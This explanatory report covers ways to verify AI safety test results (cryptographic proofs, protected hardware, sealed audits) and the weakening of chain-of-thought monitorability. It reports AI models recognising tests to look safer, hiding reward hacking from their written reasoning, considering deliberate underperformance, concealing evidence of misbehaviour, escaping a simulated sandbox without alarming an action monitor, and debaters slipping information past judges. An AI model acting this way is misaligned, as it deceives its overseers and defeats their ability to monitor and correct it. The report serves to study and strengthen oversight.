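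Let's Encrypt scheduled its old logs to close on February 28, 2026, and its current ones, Sycamore and Willow, use the new design (McPherrin, 2026, *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*). Chrome at first required every certificate to have at least one timestamp from an old-style log. DeBlasio (2025, *Discussion*) proposed dropping this rule, which no longer appears in Chrome's policy.

The few organisations that run logs include Google, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* says that five operators' logs hold most of the world's certificates. With so few operators, a couple of failures could delay new certificates, and an attacker has fewer organisations to corrupt. Logs that are cheaper to run may attract more operators. Several current operators also issue certificates, so the requirement for two operators also prevents an authority from relying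 only on its own log.

### Why authorities log their certificates

Certificate authorities log the certificates they issue because browsers reject unlogged ones. Chrome has enforced this since July 2018 for certificates issued after April 30 of that year, according to the US government notice *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one.

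An unlogged certificate is therefore almost useless to its holder. A bank won't buy one that gives its customers an error page, and a thief can't use one to pose as the bank. If browsers had required logging in 2011, they would have rejected the false Google certificate unless DigiNotar's intruder had published it in a log.

DigiNotar made a similar change after the break-in. Browsers could ask its server whether a certificate was still valid, and the server had answered "good" for any certificate that DigiNotar hadn't revoked, even ones it had no record of. From September 1, 2011, it answered "revoked" for certificates it had no record of.

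The rule also needs very little enforcement. In December 2025, agwa.name listed 16 authorities that had accidentally issued certificates without enough valid timestamps. Some or all major browsers rejected those certificates automatically. Nobody had to investigate or fine the authorities, whereas the FDA has to pursue sponsors one by one for overdue trial results.

The rule has gaps. Chrome stops enforcing it on a copy that has gone 70 days without an update. Authorities could also leave a certificate out of the logs if the customer didn't need it to work in browsers, so the logs never listed every certificate issued. DigiCert says Google has now closed this second gap by requiring authorities to log all public certificates by June 15, 2026. DigiCert no longer lets its customers opt out of the logs.

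### Why test results are different

A certificate is useful only if browsers accept it, so even someone with a false certificate has a reason to log it. But a bad test result harms its owner, who has no reason to show it to anyone and loses nothing by leaving it unlogged.

Suppose a regulator copied the browsers and rejected any AI test result that came without proof of logging. A developer with six good results and fourteen bad ones would log only the six. The hash tree would prove that those six were in the log and unaltered. It would contain no trace of the other fourteen, because an append-only log prevents people from removing entries but doesn't make them add any.

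The same limit applies to proposals for logging how developers build AI models, such as Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller's *Atlas* (2025).

A log could capture bad results only if developers had to make the entry before they knew the result, and needed the entry to get something they wanted. Medical journals created such a need for drug trials, but an AI test is much easier to run in secret beforehand.

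The released model is more like a certificate, because the developer wants other people to use it. Cloud companies and business customers could refuse to run any version that wasn't in a public log. Outsiders would then have a nearly complete list of the versions in use and could ask for each one's test results.

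## Cryptographic proof of AI test results

Even if a developer logs every version of a model it releases, outsiders usually can't rerun the safety tests because they don't have the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine what it does). They have to take the developer's word for the scores. Researchers have proposed several ways to check a developer's claims while keeping the weights secret.

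| Method | What it shows | Who can check it | Cost | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave these answers | Anyone | 70 to 95 times ordinary use | The cryptography |
| Protected hardware | A committed model got this score | Anyone | 48 times ordinary use in a prototype | The chip's maker |
| Random checks | Customers mostly get the committed model | The auditor | About 1% slower service, plus some proofs | The auditor, and in the prototype the chip's maker |
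| Sealed audit | How often the system fails in real use | Anyone | Judging a few hundred real replies | Independent judges |

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to AI tests. A developer would use their system like this:

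1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to one exact model.
2. It runs the model on every question in a public test and saves the answers.
3. For each answer, software produces a proof that a model with that hash gives that answer to that question.
4. Anyone can check the proofs, mark the answers and work out the score.

A proof takes far less time to check than to produce. Roughly, the software turns the model's calculation into pairs of polynomials that are equal only if every step was right. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so once the developer has committed to them, it's enough to compare them at one random point. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that picks from about $2^{124}$ values. With a degree of one million, a false calculation would pass this comparison with a probability of at most

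$$\frac{10^6}{2^{124}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-32}.$$

In 2024, cryptographic proof of AI test results worked only for tiny models. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters (weights). Proving a single token (a word or part of one) took 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, and checking the proof took under 3 seconds. A 100-token answer would have needed about 77 hours of proving, though several computers could have shared the work.

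*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, another system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method is much faster. It commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network. However, it also has to reveal some of the weights.

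Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system called FlashProve in November. Solberg reports that it can handle Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, about 1.6 million times as many as the 2024 model. On one H100, a common AI chip, it processes about 111 tokens a second in blocks of 1,024. At that speed, a developer could prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions in about two and a half hours.

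FlashProve is still a prototype, and one description of it calls it "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Proving an answer costs 70 to 95 times as much as producing it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). By default, each proof covers only one token, which is enough for the letter of a multiple-choice answer but not for an essay. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply by a looser standard. Even then, Solberg says, someone can cut off the end of a reply and the rest will still pass. A developer could therefore remove a harmful last paragraph and still have a valid proof.

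Sable, Solberg's own system, proves whole replies, including where they stop. It can prove a 4,096-token reply from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds for about 6 cents, so proving 1,000 such replies would take about a day on one chip and cost $64. However, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. Sable therefore mainly suits models whose weights are already public, and outsiders with enough hardware can test those themselves. Its longest proofs cover 16,384 tokens, which is too short for many tests in which an AI agent works for hours.

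Both systems also prove that the answers came from a slightly altered version of the model. Rounding errors normally vary with the hardware and software running a model, so the systems replace ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that always gives the same result. Solberg reports that FlashProve's altered model chooses a different next token from the original at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions. A proven score therefore applies only approximately to the model customers use, unless the developer gives them the altered version.

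A developer can choose how much of a proven result to show. South and colleagues describe a way to prove the total score while keeping the individual answers private, which would stop competitors from using the answers to train copies of the model. But readers could then miss patterns in the answers. For example, a face-recognition system might score well overall but be much less accurate for women and for people who aren't white.

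### Testing inside protected hardware

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) avoid slow proofs by running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and marking software, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs an attestation that links the model's hash to the test and the score. The attestation goes into a public log. The same kind of hardware can later sign each reply to a customer, who can check that the reply came from the model with that score.

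The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with built-in protection to reduce this to about 5 times.

The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on the ordinary chip. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the compression. Their protocol lets a developer certify that one model is a compressed version of another, so that an audit of the small one can stand in for an audit of the large one. However, a compressed model could seem safer than the original only because it is less capable.

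Everyone involved has to trust the company that makes the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Running the test on several companies' hardware would let readers choose which company to trust, but a flaw in any one company's hardware could leak the weights or the questions. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Nvidia's guarantee for its protected H100 chips excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A developer that owns the chips would have both the access and a motive for such an attack, so it would be safer to run the test in a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

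An attestation also doesn't show that the test was a good one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes similar hardware for AI systems that help score grant applications. The hardware would show which model and scoring rules produced a score, but not whether the score was fair. A signed record of one scoring also wouldn't by itself rule out that the agency had scored the application five times and kept the result it preferred.

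### Checking which model customers get

A developer could prove a good score for one model and then give customers a cheaper one. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random checks to catch this. The developer first commits to a model. An auditor then sends requests that look like any customer's, and after each reply identifies itself and demands a proof. Because of rounding errors, the proof can't require an exact match, so it measures how far the probabilities behind the reply are from those the committed model would have given.

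A single check often misses cheating. If the developer runs the right model at lower precision than advertised, a check may flag as few as 1.3% of the affected replies, although it flags at least 42% of replies from a different model altogether. Many checks together are much more powerful. Suppose the developer cheats on 10% of requests and a check flags 1% of those. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the developer, and the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is

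$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 3{,}000.$$

If the developer swaps in a different model for the same 10% of requests, about 70 checks are enough.

Keeping the necessary records slows the service by 1% or less. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the reply, but a few thousand proofs would add little to the workload of a company that answers billions of requests. The prototype produced its proofs in protected Intel hardware, so it relied on Intel as well as on the auditor's honesty. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the reliance on Intel but require more computation.

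Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest developer wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. That assumption is reasonable for overcharging but less so for safety. A developer might use a more cautious model only for requests that seem to come from safety researchers, perhaps one in a thousand. With the same 1% chance of flagging a bad reply, an auditor would need about 300,000 checks, and no number would be enough if the developer could recognise the auditor.

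### Auditing real use

The model itself may recognise a test and behave better during it. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, works out how much this distorts the result. Suppose a model's true failure rate is $p$, it recognises a test case with probability $d$, and recognition reduces its failures by a fraction $e$. An ordinary audit then finds a failure rate of

$$(1-d)\,p + d\,(1-e)\,p = p\,(1-de).$$

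If the model actually fails 4% of the time, recognises 80% of test cases and avoids 90% of its failures on those, the audit measures a failure rate of $0.04 \times (1 - 0.72)$, or about 1.1%. More test cases would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 4%.

In October 2026, deVadoss proposed sealed audits as a solution. The auditor randomly chooses in advance which future requests to examine, such as the 17th and the 204th, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. The model then answers real users without knowing which replies will count. Afterwards, independent judges mark the chosen replies and the auditor reveals the list. Since nothing distinguishes the chosen requests beforehand, the audit finds the true 4% on average. The commitment also stops the auditor from choosing different replies after seeing them.

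In deVadoss's main example, a system passes if 400 cases give good evidence that it fails less than 5% of the time, which allows at most 11 failures. A system with a true failure rate of 6% that always recognises tests and avoids 60% of its failures on them would pass an ordinary audit 74% of the time and a sealed one 0.2% of the time.

Sampling real requests also prevents the developer from choosing an easy mix of tasks. In deVadoss's simulations, unacceptable systems passed 46% of the time when developers could describe their system's typical uses as they liked, compared with 0.2% when the description was honest. All these figures come from calculations and simulations, since deVadoss has not tried a sealed audit on a real AI system.

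A real sealed audit would be harder to run. The judges would have to read private conversations and stay independent of the developer, and the model would have to be unable to tell when it was being judged. A sample of 400 requests would also probably miss rare dangers. If the model gives serious help with a weapon in one request in 10,000, there is a 96% chance that the sample includes no such case. Sealed audits seem best for fairly common failures that judges can recognise, such as bad medical advice. Developers still have to test for dangerous abilities before release, when there are no real users to sample.

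### The runs without a proof

The first three methods can show that a particular result or reply is genuine, but they cannot show that the developer hid no other runs.

Proofs take a lot of computation, but that doesn't discourage selective certification. South and colleagues point out that a developer can run its model first and produce the proofs later, which they call "predict, then prove". This makes sense for customers who want quick answers, but it also lets a developer run twenty tests without proofs and then generate proofs for only the six it wants to publish.

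Exact proofs do prevent one kind of selection, in which a developer repeats a test until it gets a lucky score. Repeating a test can change the score because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Sable derives these random choices from a number that the developer doesn't pick, so the same model, question and number always give the same answer. The developer could still try again with a different prompt or slightly different weights.

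A regulator could also require a proof for each test on a fixed list, but that wouldn't reveal runs of other tests. Readers need to know the total number of runs to notice those.

### Numbering the runs

One way to count test runs is to have protected hardware give each run a number and log it before the run starts. The developer would then have, say, two days to publish the result, and anyone could see which results were missing.

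*Attestable Audits* logs the score only after the run has finished, and its protocol isn't designed to resist attacks that stop the system from working. Someone who controlled the machine and expected a bad score could switch it off before the score was logged. Logging the start of each run would leave evidence of any that didn't finish. Honest runs also crash sometimes, so the rules should require the developer to repeat an unfinished run with the same model and questions or accept a fail.

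Numbering attempts covers only the protected hardware, so a developer could still rehearse on its ordinary machines if it had the questions or similar ones. It could also restart the count by changing the model, because altering a single weight produces a new hash. If it had 27 variants, it could test each once and announce that the best one had passed on its first attempt. The log would therefore have to count attempts by developer and test, not by model.

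Adding an entry at the start of each run seems a small change to the prototype. The larger obstacle is running the biggest models in protected hardware. These models need several AI chips, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that a protected environment couldn't yet span several chips.

### Accounting for chips and weights

An inspector could try to find runs on a developer's other machines by accounting for all of the developer's computing time, but the records would have to be extremely precise. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, while a safety test that runs on eight chips for an hour uses eight. Records that accounted for 99% of the company's computing time would still leave enough for over a million hidden tests. Even perfect totals wouldn't reveal a test that the developer had recorded as ordinary customer use.

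Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to catch large training runs that break agreed rules. Chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights they hold in memory. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared training run each one came from.

Checking random snapshots of chip activity would be much better at finding undeclared training runs than at finding hidden tests. If each of 100,000 chips saves one snapshot an hour, an undeclared training run on 10,000 chips for 30 days leaves 7.2 million snapshots. An inspector who checks 1,000 random snapshots from the whole year is almost certain to find at least one from that run. The same inspector has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of finding any from a one-hour test on eight chips, which leaves eight snapshots.

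A snapshot taken during a hidden test might not reveal the test either, since it would show which model was on the chip but not what anyone had asked it. Snapshots could still help an auditor find undeclared versions of a model, such as one without safeguards. Both schemes also miss chips the inspectors don't know about, including any the developer rents under another name.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training could support the snapshots, but so far they are practical only as spot checks. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a proof covering 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one machine would need about 80,000 years to cover ten trillion tokens.

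These proposals are the furthest from use. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya sketches a system that rival countries could use to check each other's AI computing under an arms-control-style agreement, but calls it a working draft and asks experts to point out mistakes. Building such a system just to find missing safety tests would be excessive, but if governments built one to enforce a treaty, auditors might get some use from it.

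### An outsider who keeps the questions

An easier approach would be for an outside organisation to write the questions, keep them secret and record every attempt. The developer couldn't run the test without the organisation, so the organisation's count of attempts would be complete for that test.

The questions also have to stay secret after the first attempt. If the organisation sends them to the developer's own servers, the developer can save them and practise on them. Protected hardware would prevent this, as in *Attestable Audits*, where the developer never sees the auditor's questions. The developer would still learn something from each score, so the organisation would have to replace its questions regularly.

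The organisation might also withhold the count, as Arena's policy lets it do with private variants. A regulator could accept the test only if the count is published.

The number of attempts should also affect what counts as a pass. deVadoss simulates a company that seeks certification 24 times. Each time, there is a 70% chance that its system is good, with a failure rate of 2%, and otherwise the system fails 5% of the time, just too often to deserve a pass. The simulation compares three rules:

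| Rule | Good systems that pass | Chance of at least one wrong pass in 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Same standard every time | 94% | 23% |
| Halve the allowed chance of error at each attempt | 21% | 1% |
| Spend from an error allowance that each pass tops up | 92% | 34% |

Under the third rule, only about 3% of passes are wrong, but a company that makes many attempts is quite likely to get a wrong pass. This would be fine for a customer-service chatbot, where a wrong pass does limited harm. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, one wrong pass could be a disaster, so it would make sense to demand stronger evidence at each attempt, even if some safe models then failed.

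This proposal is the closest to being used. Gray Swan, for example, already keeps its questions private, and it would need no new cryptography to publish how many private evaluations each developer bought before a release.

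## What AI models write of their reasoning

A cryptographic proof can show which model wrote a reply, but not what led the model to write it. Developers mostly try to find that out by reading the model's chain of thought, which means that much of the evidence comes from the model being audited.

Reading the chain of thought is useful. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that hacked into Hugging Face if it had been running. But such a monitor can react only to what a model writes down.

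### A witness statement

A language model writes one token at a time, running a calculation involving billions of weights to choose each one. Only the chosen token is added to the text, so most of the calculation leaves no trace there. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each choice records less than 17 bits of information, since $2^{17}$ is about 131,000.

A chain of thought is therefore a model's account of its reasoning, which may be incomplete or inaccurate. If a developer saved every word in an append-only log, auditors would know that nobody had removed anything, but they still wouldn't know what the model had left out.

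*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines coverage as whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. It separates this from legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and faithfulness (whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning). Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan and writes three true sentences about the applicant's income and debts. If the applicant's postcode tipped the decision and the text doesn't mention it, the account is incomplete.

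Davies and Bearman say that no single test catches every kind of unfaithful reasoning. Testers can plant a cue and see whether the text mentions it, which helps find justifications the model made up after settling on an answer. They can cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the model does worse, which shows whether the words mattered. They can also reword the text without changing its meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

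### Planting a hint

The best-known test with planted cues comes from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises its results and repeats the test on a wider range of models. It works like this:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
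3. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so lack of space wasn't the reason. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result improved the rates a little and then stopped helping. When that training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

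At such rates, a reader learns little when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a hint changes 300 answers out of 1,000, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. Then 925 chains of thought don't mention the hint, and it changed the answer in 225 of them, or 24%, which is not much lower than the 30% for all answers. If the model mentioned the hint in 90% of the cases where it changed the answer, the figure would fall to 4%, and the reader could reasonably take the lack of a mention as evidence that the hint hadn't changed the answer.

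Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. An AI judge decided that the models had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size explained very little of the difference, and the kind of hint mattered more.

| Hint | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
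|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data seem to contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that looked like cheating more often than they acknowledged social pressure. Monitoring may therefore catch cheating fairly well, but it would miss a lot of flattery of the user.

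These rates also depend heavily on the judging method. Young used a second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three AI judges, and got 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 98.9% and 68.3%, ranking it first and seventh of the 12. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double the earlier 39%. Young thinks the difference is probably due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

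### What changed in 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described most leading models as fairly monitorable. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI considered this good news because a model that can't control its reasoning text will probably also struggle to hide things in it.

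That picture changed in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card reported a substantial decrease in monitorability, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such decreases. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this unfavourable result.

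In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes. The researchers measured how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control its reasoning text when asked. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training could do more without writing, and some design changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve control over the reasoning, whereas results in March had suggested that further training reduced it. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI had dismissed one of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, in October.

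The UK's AISI came to a similar view in December, having predicted in May that AI would become harder to oversee. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One AISI test shows what developers could lose if they can't read models' reasoning. The institute asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) while a monitor watched only their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

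The 45% excludes runs where the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, watching a model's actions doesn't seem to be an adequate replacement for reading its reasoning.

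### Reasoning that was never written

A chain of thought can leave something out because the model didn't need to write it, just as most people don't write out 7 + 5. AISI measured this with maths problems. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. None of the models AISI had tested before got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. (These times measure difficulty, and the model itself may have taken seconds.)

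This matters because a model's written reasoning is most reliable when the model can't do the task without it. If a harmful plan takes a person half an hour to work out, a model at the 6-minute level would probably have to write some of it down, where a monitor could find it, but a model at the 40-minute level might not. Maths problems may be a poor guide to plans of that kind, but the increase is nearly sevenfold, so the concern could hold even if the estimates are quite inaccurate.

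Ordinary progress seems to be partly causing the loss of chain-of-thought monitorability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI's leaders also proposed perplexity as the measure for limiting AI's abilities, and such a limit might slow the loss of monitorability too.

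A model's design may add to the problem. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra is a "looped transformer", which runs its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes anything. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the reports.

Such omissions are innocent. There is strong evidence that they happen, though most of it comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once.

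### Training that rewards pleasing text

A model can also learn to leave things out because its training rewarded text that looked good. The clearest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The company studied a small training run, separate from its commercial models, in which the reasoning text affected the reward. It looked for reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task.

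Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The model hacked without mentioning it in 11.2% of cases at the start and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning text no longer affected the reward, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the reward probably caused the model to mention them less often in the first run.

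A developer who relied on the model's written reasoning could have concluded that hacking was falling when it was rising. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks and the number rose in line with the signs of hacking in its solutions, reaching 126 by the end of the run. The model would have mentioned 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end, so a monitor that counted mentions would show a 10% drop while hacking had risen by 26%.

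*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that developers penalised for deceptive reasoning. The model learned to hide the signs of this reasoning but continued the behaviour.

The pressure can also be indirect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Pachocki and others, 2025) explains that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give answers that people like may also change its reasoning. Developers can also create pressure by fixing the flaws that a monitor finds. If they do this over many training runs, the hacks that remain will tend to be the ones that models don't write about in their reasoning.

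### Deliberate withholding

The most worrying possibility is that a model leaves something out of its written reasoning to mislead readers. To do this, it needs some control over its reasoning, and that control has been growing. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially better at controlling its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1.

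Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for the length of the text. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew because the test didn't exist when Google released the model. Comparing a model with its predecessor is normal, so DeepMind may not have meant to flatter Argon, but a reader who saw only that comparison could be wrongly reassured.

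AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use.

There are a few signs of motive. For example, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Kovařík and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised a test, considered giving wrong answers so that its developer would still release it, and then decided to answer correctly. The model wrote all of this in its reasoning, apparently without realising that anyone would read it, but a later model might realise that its reasoning is read.

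Deliberate withholding in normal use therefore has the weakest evidence of the three explanations. That isn't very reassuring, since successful withholding would leave nothing in the text for researchers to find. They could test for it by making the task too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. If the missing reasoning then appears, the omission probably wasn't deliberate. If it stays missing, they have more reason to suspect that it was.

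### Leaving the text alone

Training pressure can make a model's written reasoning less honest, so developers can avoid rewarding or penalising it. DeepMind's comparison suggests that this works, at least in a small run. However, correcting the reasoning could also teach the model to reason more safely, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls for more research on this trade-off. Avoiding rewards and penalties also doesn't address reasoning that the model never writes.

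Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding the text after all, but in a way that doesn't depend on whether a monitor likes it. Their method rewards reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. In information theory, the amount of information that a text $T$ carries about an output $Y$ is

$$I(Y;T) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T),$$

where $H(Y)$ measures a reader's uncertainty about the output before seeing the text and $H(Y \mid T)$ the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a reply is equally likely to be safe or harmful, the reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the text lets the reader predict correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text carries 0.53 bits.

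The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. This is promising, but a text can predict an output well without explaining it. For example, "I will approve the loan" predicts the decision but doesn't reveal whether the applicant's postcode influenced it.

### Confessions

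OpenAI has also tried asking a model for a separate report, called a confession, after it answers the user (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). A system message requests the confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate AI model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the original answer.

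In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model failed to do this but still wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong.

A model trained this way can gain by confessing. Willison (2026) quotes four of the OpenAI researchers, who compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the culprit collects a reward for turning themselves in and keeps the proceeds of the crime. Li's proposed contract for drug research is similar in that the scientist's pay doesn't depend on what they report.

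OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. The model therefore left about 9% of its failures unconfessed if it broke its instructions half the time, or 22% if it did so a fifth of the time. The lower figure is probably closer because the tasks were meant to provoke failures, but readers need the failure rate to be sure.

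A better reason for optimism comes from an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model using a weak, easily fooled grader for both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, and their real accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed in nearly all the cases where it had broken its instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent lie.

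Confessions also worked when the model had written no reasoning before its answer, so they may remain useful as chains of thought become less informative. But they are still the model's own testimony, and a model can't confess to something it doesn't know. Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. OpenAI used little computing power and data, and calls the work a proof of concept.

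Developers would need to be careful about how they use confessions, even if the reward doesn't penalize a model for confessing. If a company trains several versions of a model and drops those that confess the most, it will tend to keep versions that confess less. Korbak, Pachocki and the other researchers warned about the same slow pressure on chains of thought.

### A rival that looks for omissions

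AI debate applies the theory of competing informed parties by rewarding a second model for exposing what the first leaves out. In one version, one model makes a claim about a long calculation and the other can challenge any step. The judge checks only the disputed step, so a person can settle a question that would take too long to check in full.

A good debate can lead to the right verdict and still give the judge a selective picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly while choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Suppose two models debate whether a software update is safe. The update is safe, and there are ten good reasons to think so, but the honest model needs only three to win. It could pick the three that also make a particular supplier look good. Its rival gains nothing by raising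 the other seven, because they are also evidence that the update is safe.

Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical model of debate. At each step, a debater reports a probability, and the judge can't penalise a very small error. The debater can therefore shift its reports slightly to convey something unrelated to the question. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the information conveyed in each round, and doubling the number of rounds can double the total. Their main concern is the information a debater can covertly add, but the same freedom also lets it omit information.

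One suggestion is to have the rival check for small errors that repeatedly lean in the same direction over several rounds. This limits the tactic but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't stop every other kind of selection. The results are theoretical, so nobody knows yet how much trouble the tactic would cause with real models.

A rival that reads only the first model's chain of thought has no more information than any other monitor. It would do better if it could rerun the first model with one detail changed, as researchers do when they add or remove a hint. In the loan example, it could change only the postcode and see whether the bank's model still rejected the applicant.

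### Who gets to read it

Most leading developers don't show customers the raw chain of thought, and some provide a summary instead. This can hide much of what the model disclosed. Young, using a rough keyword count, found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. These omissions may not be deceptive, since people who ask a multiple-choice question usually want a short answer. But someone who sees only the answer would miss most of these disclosures.

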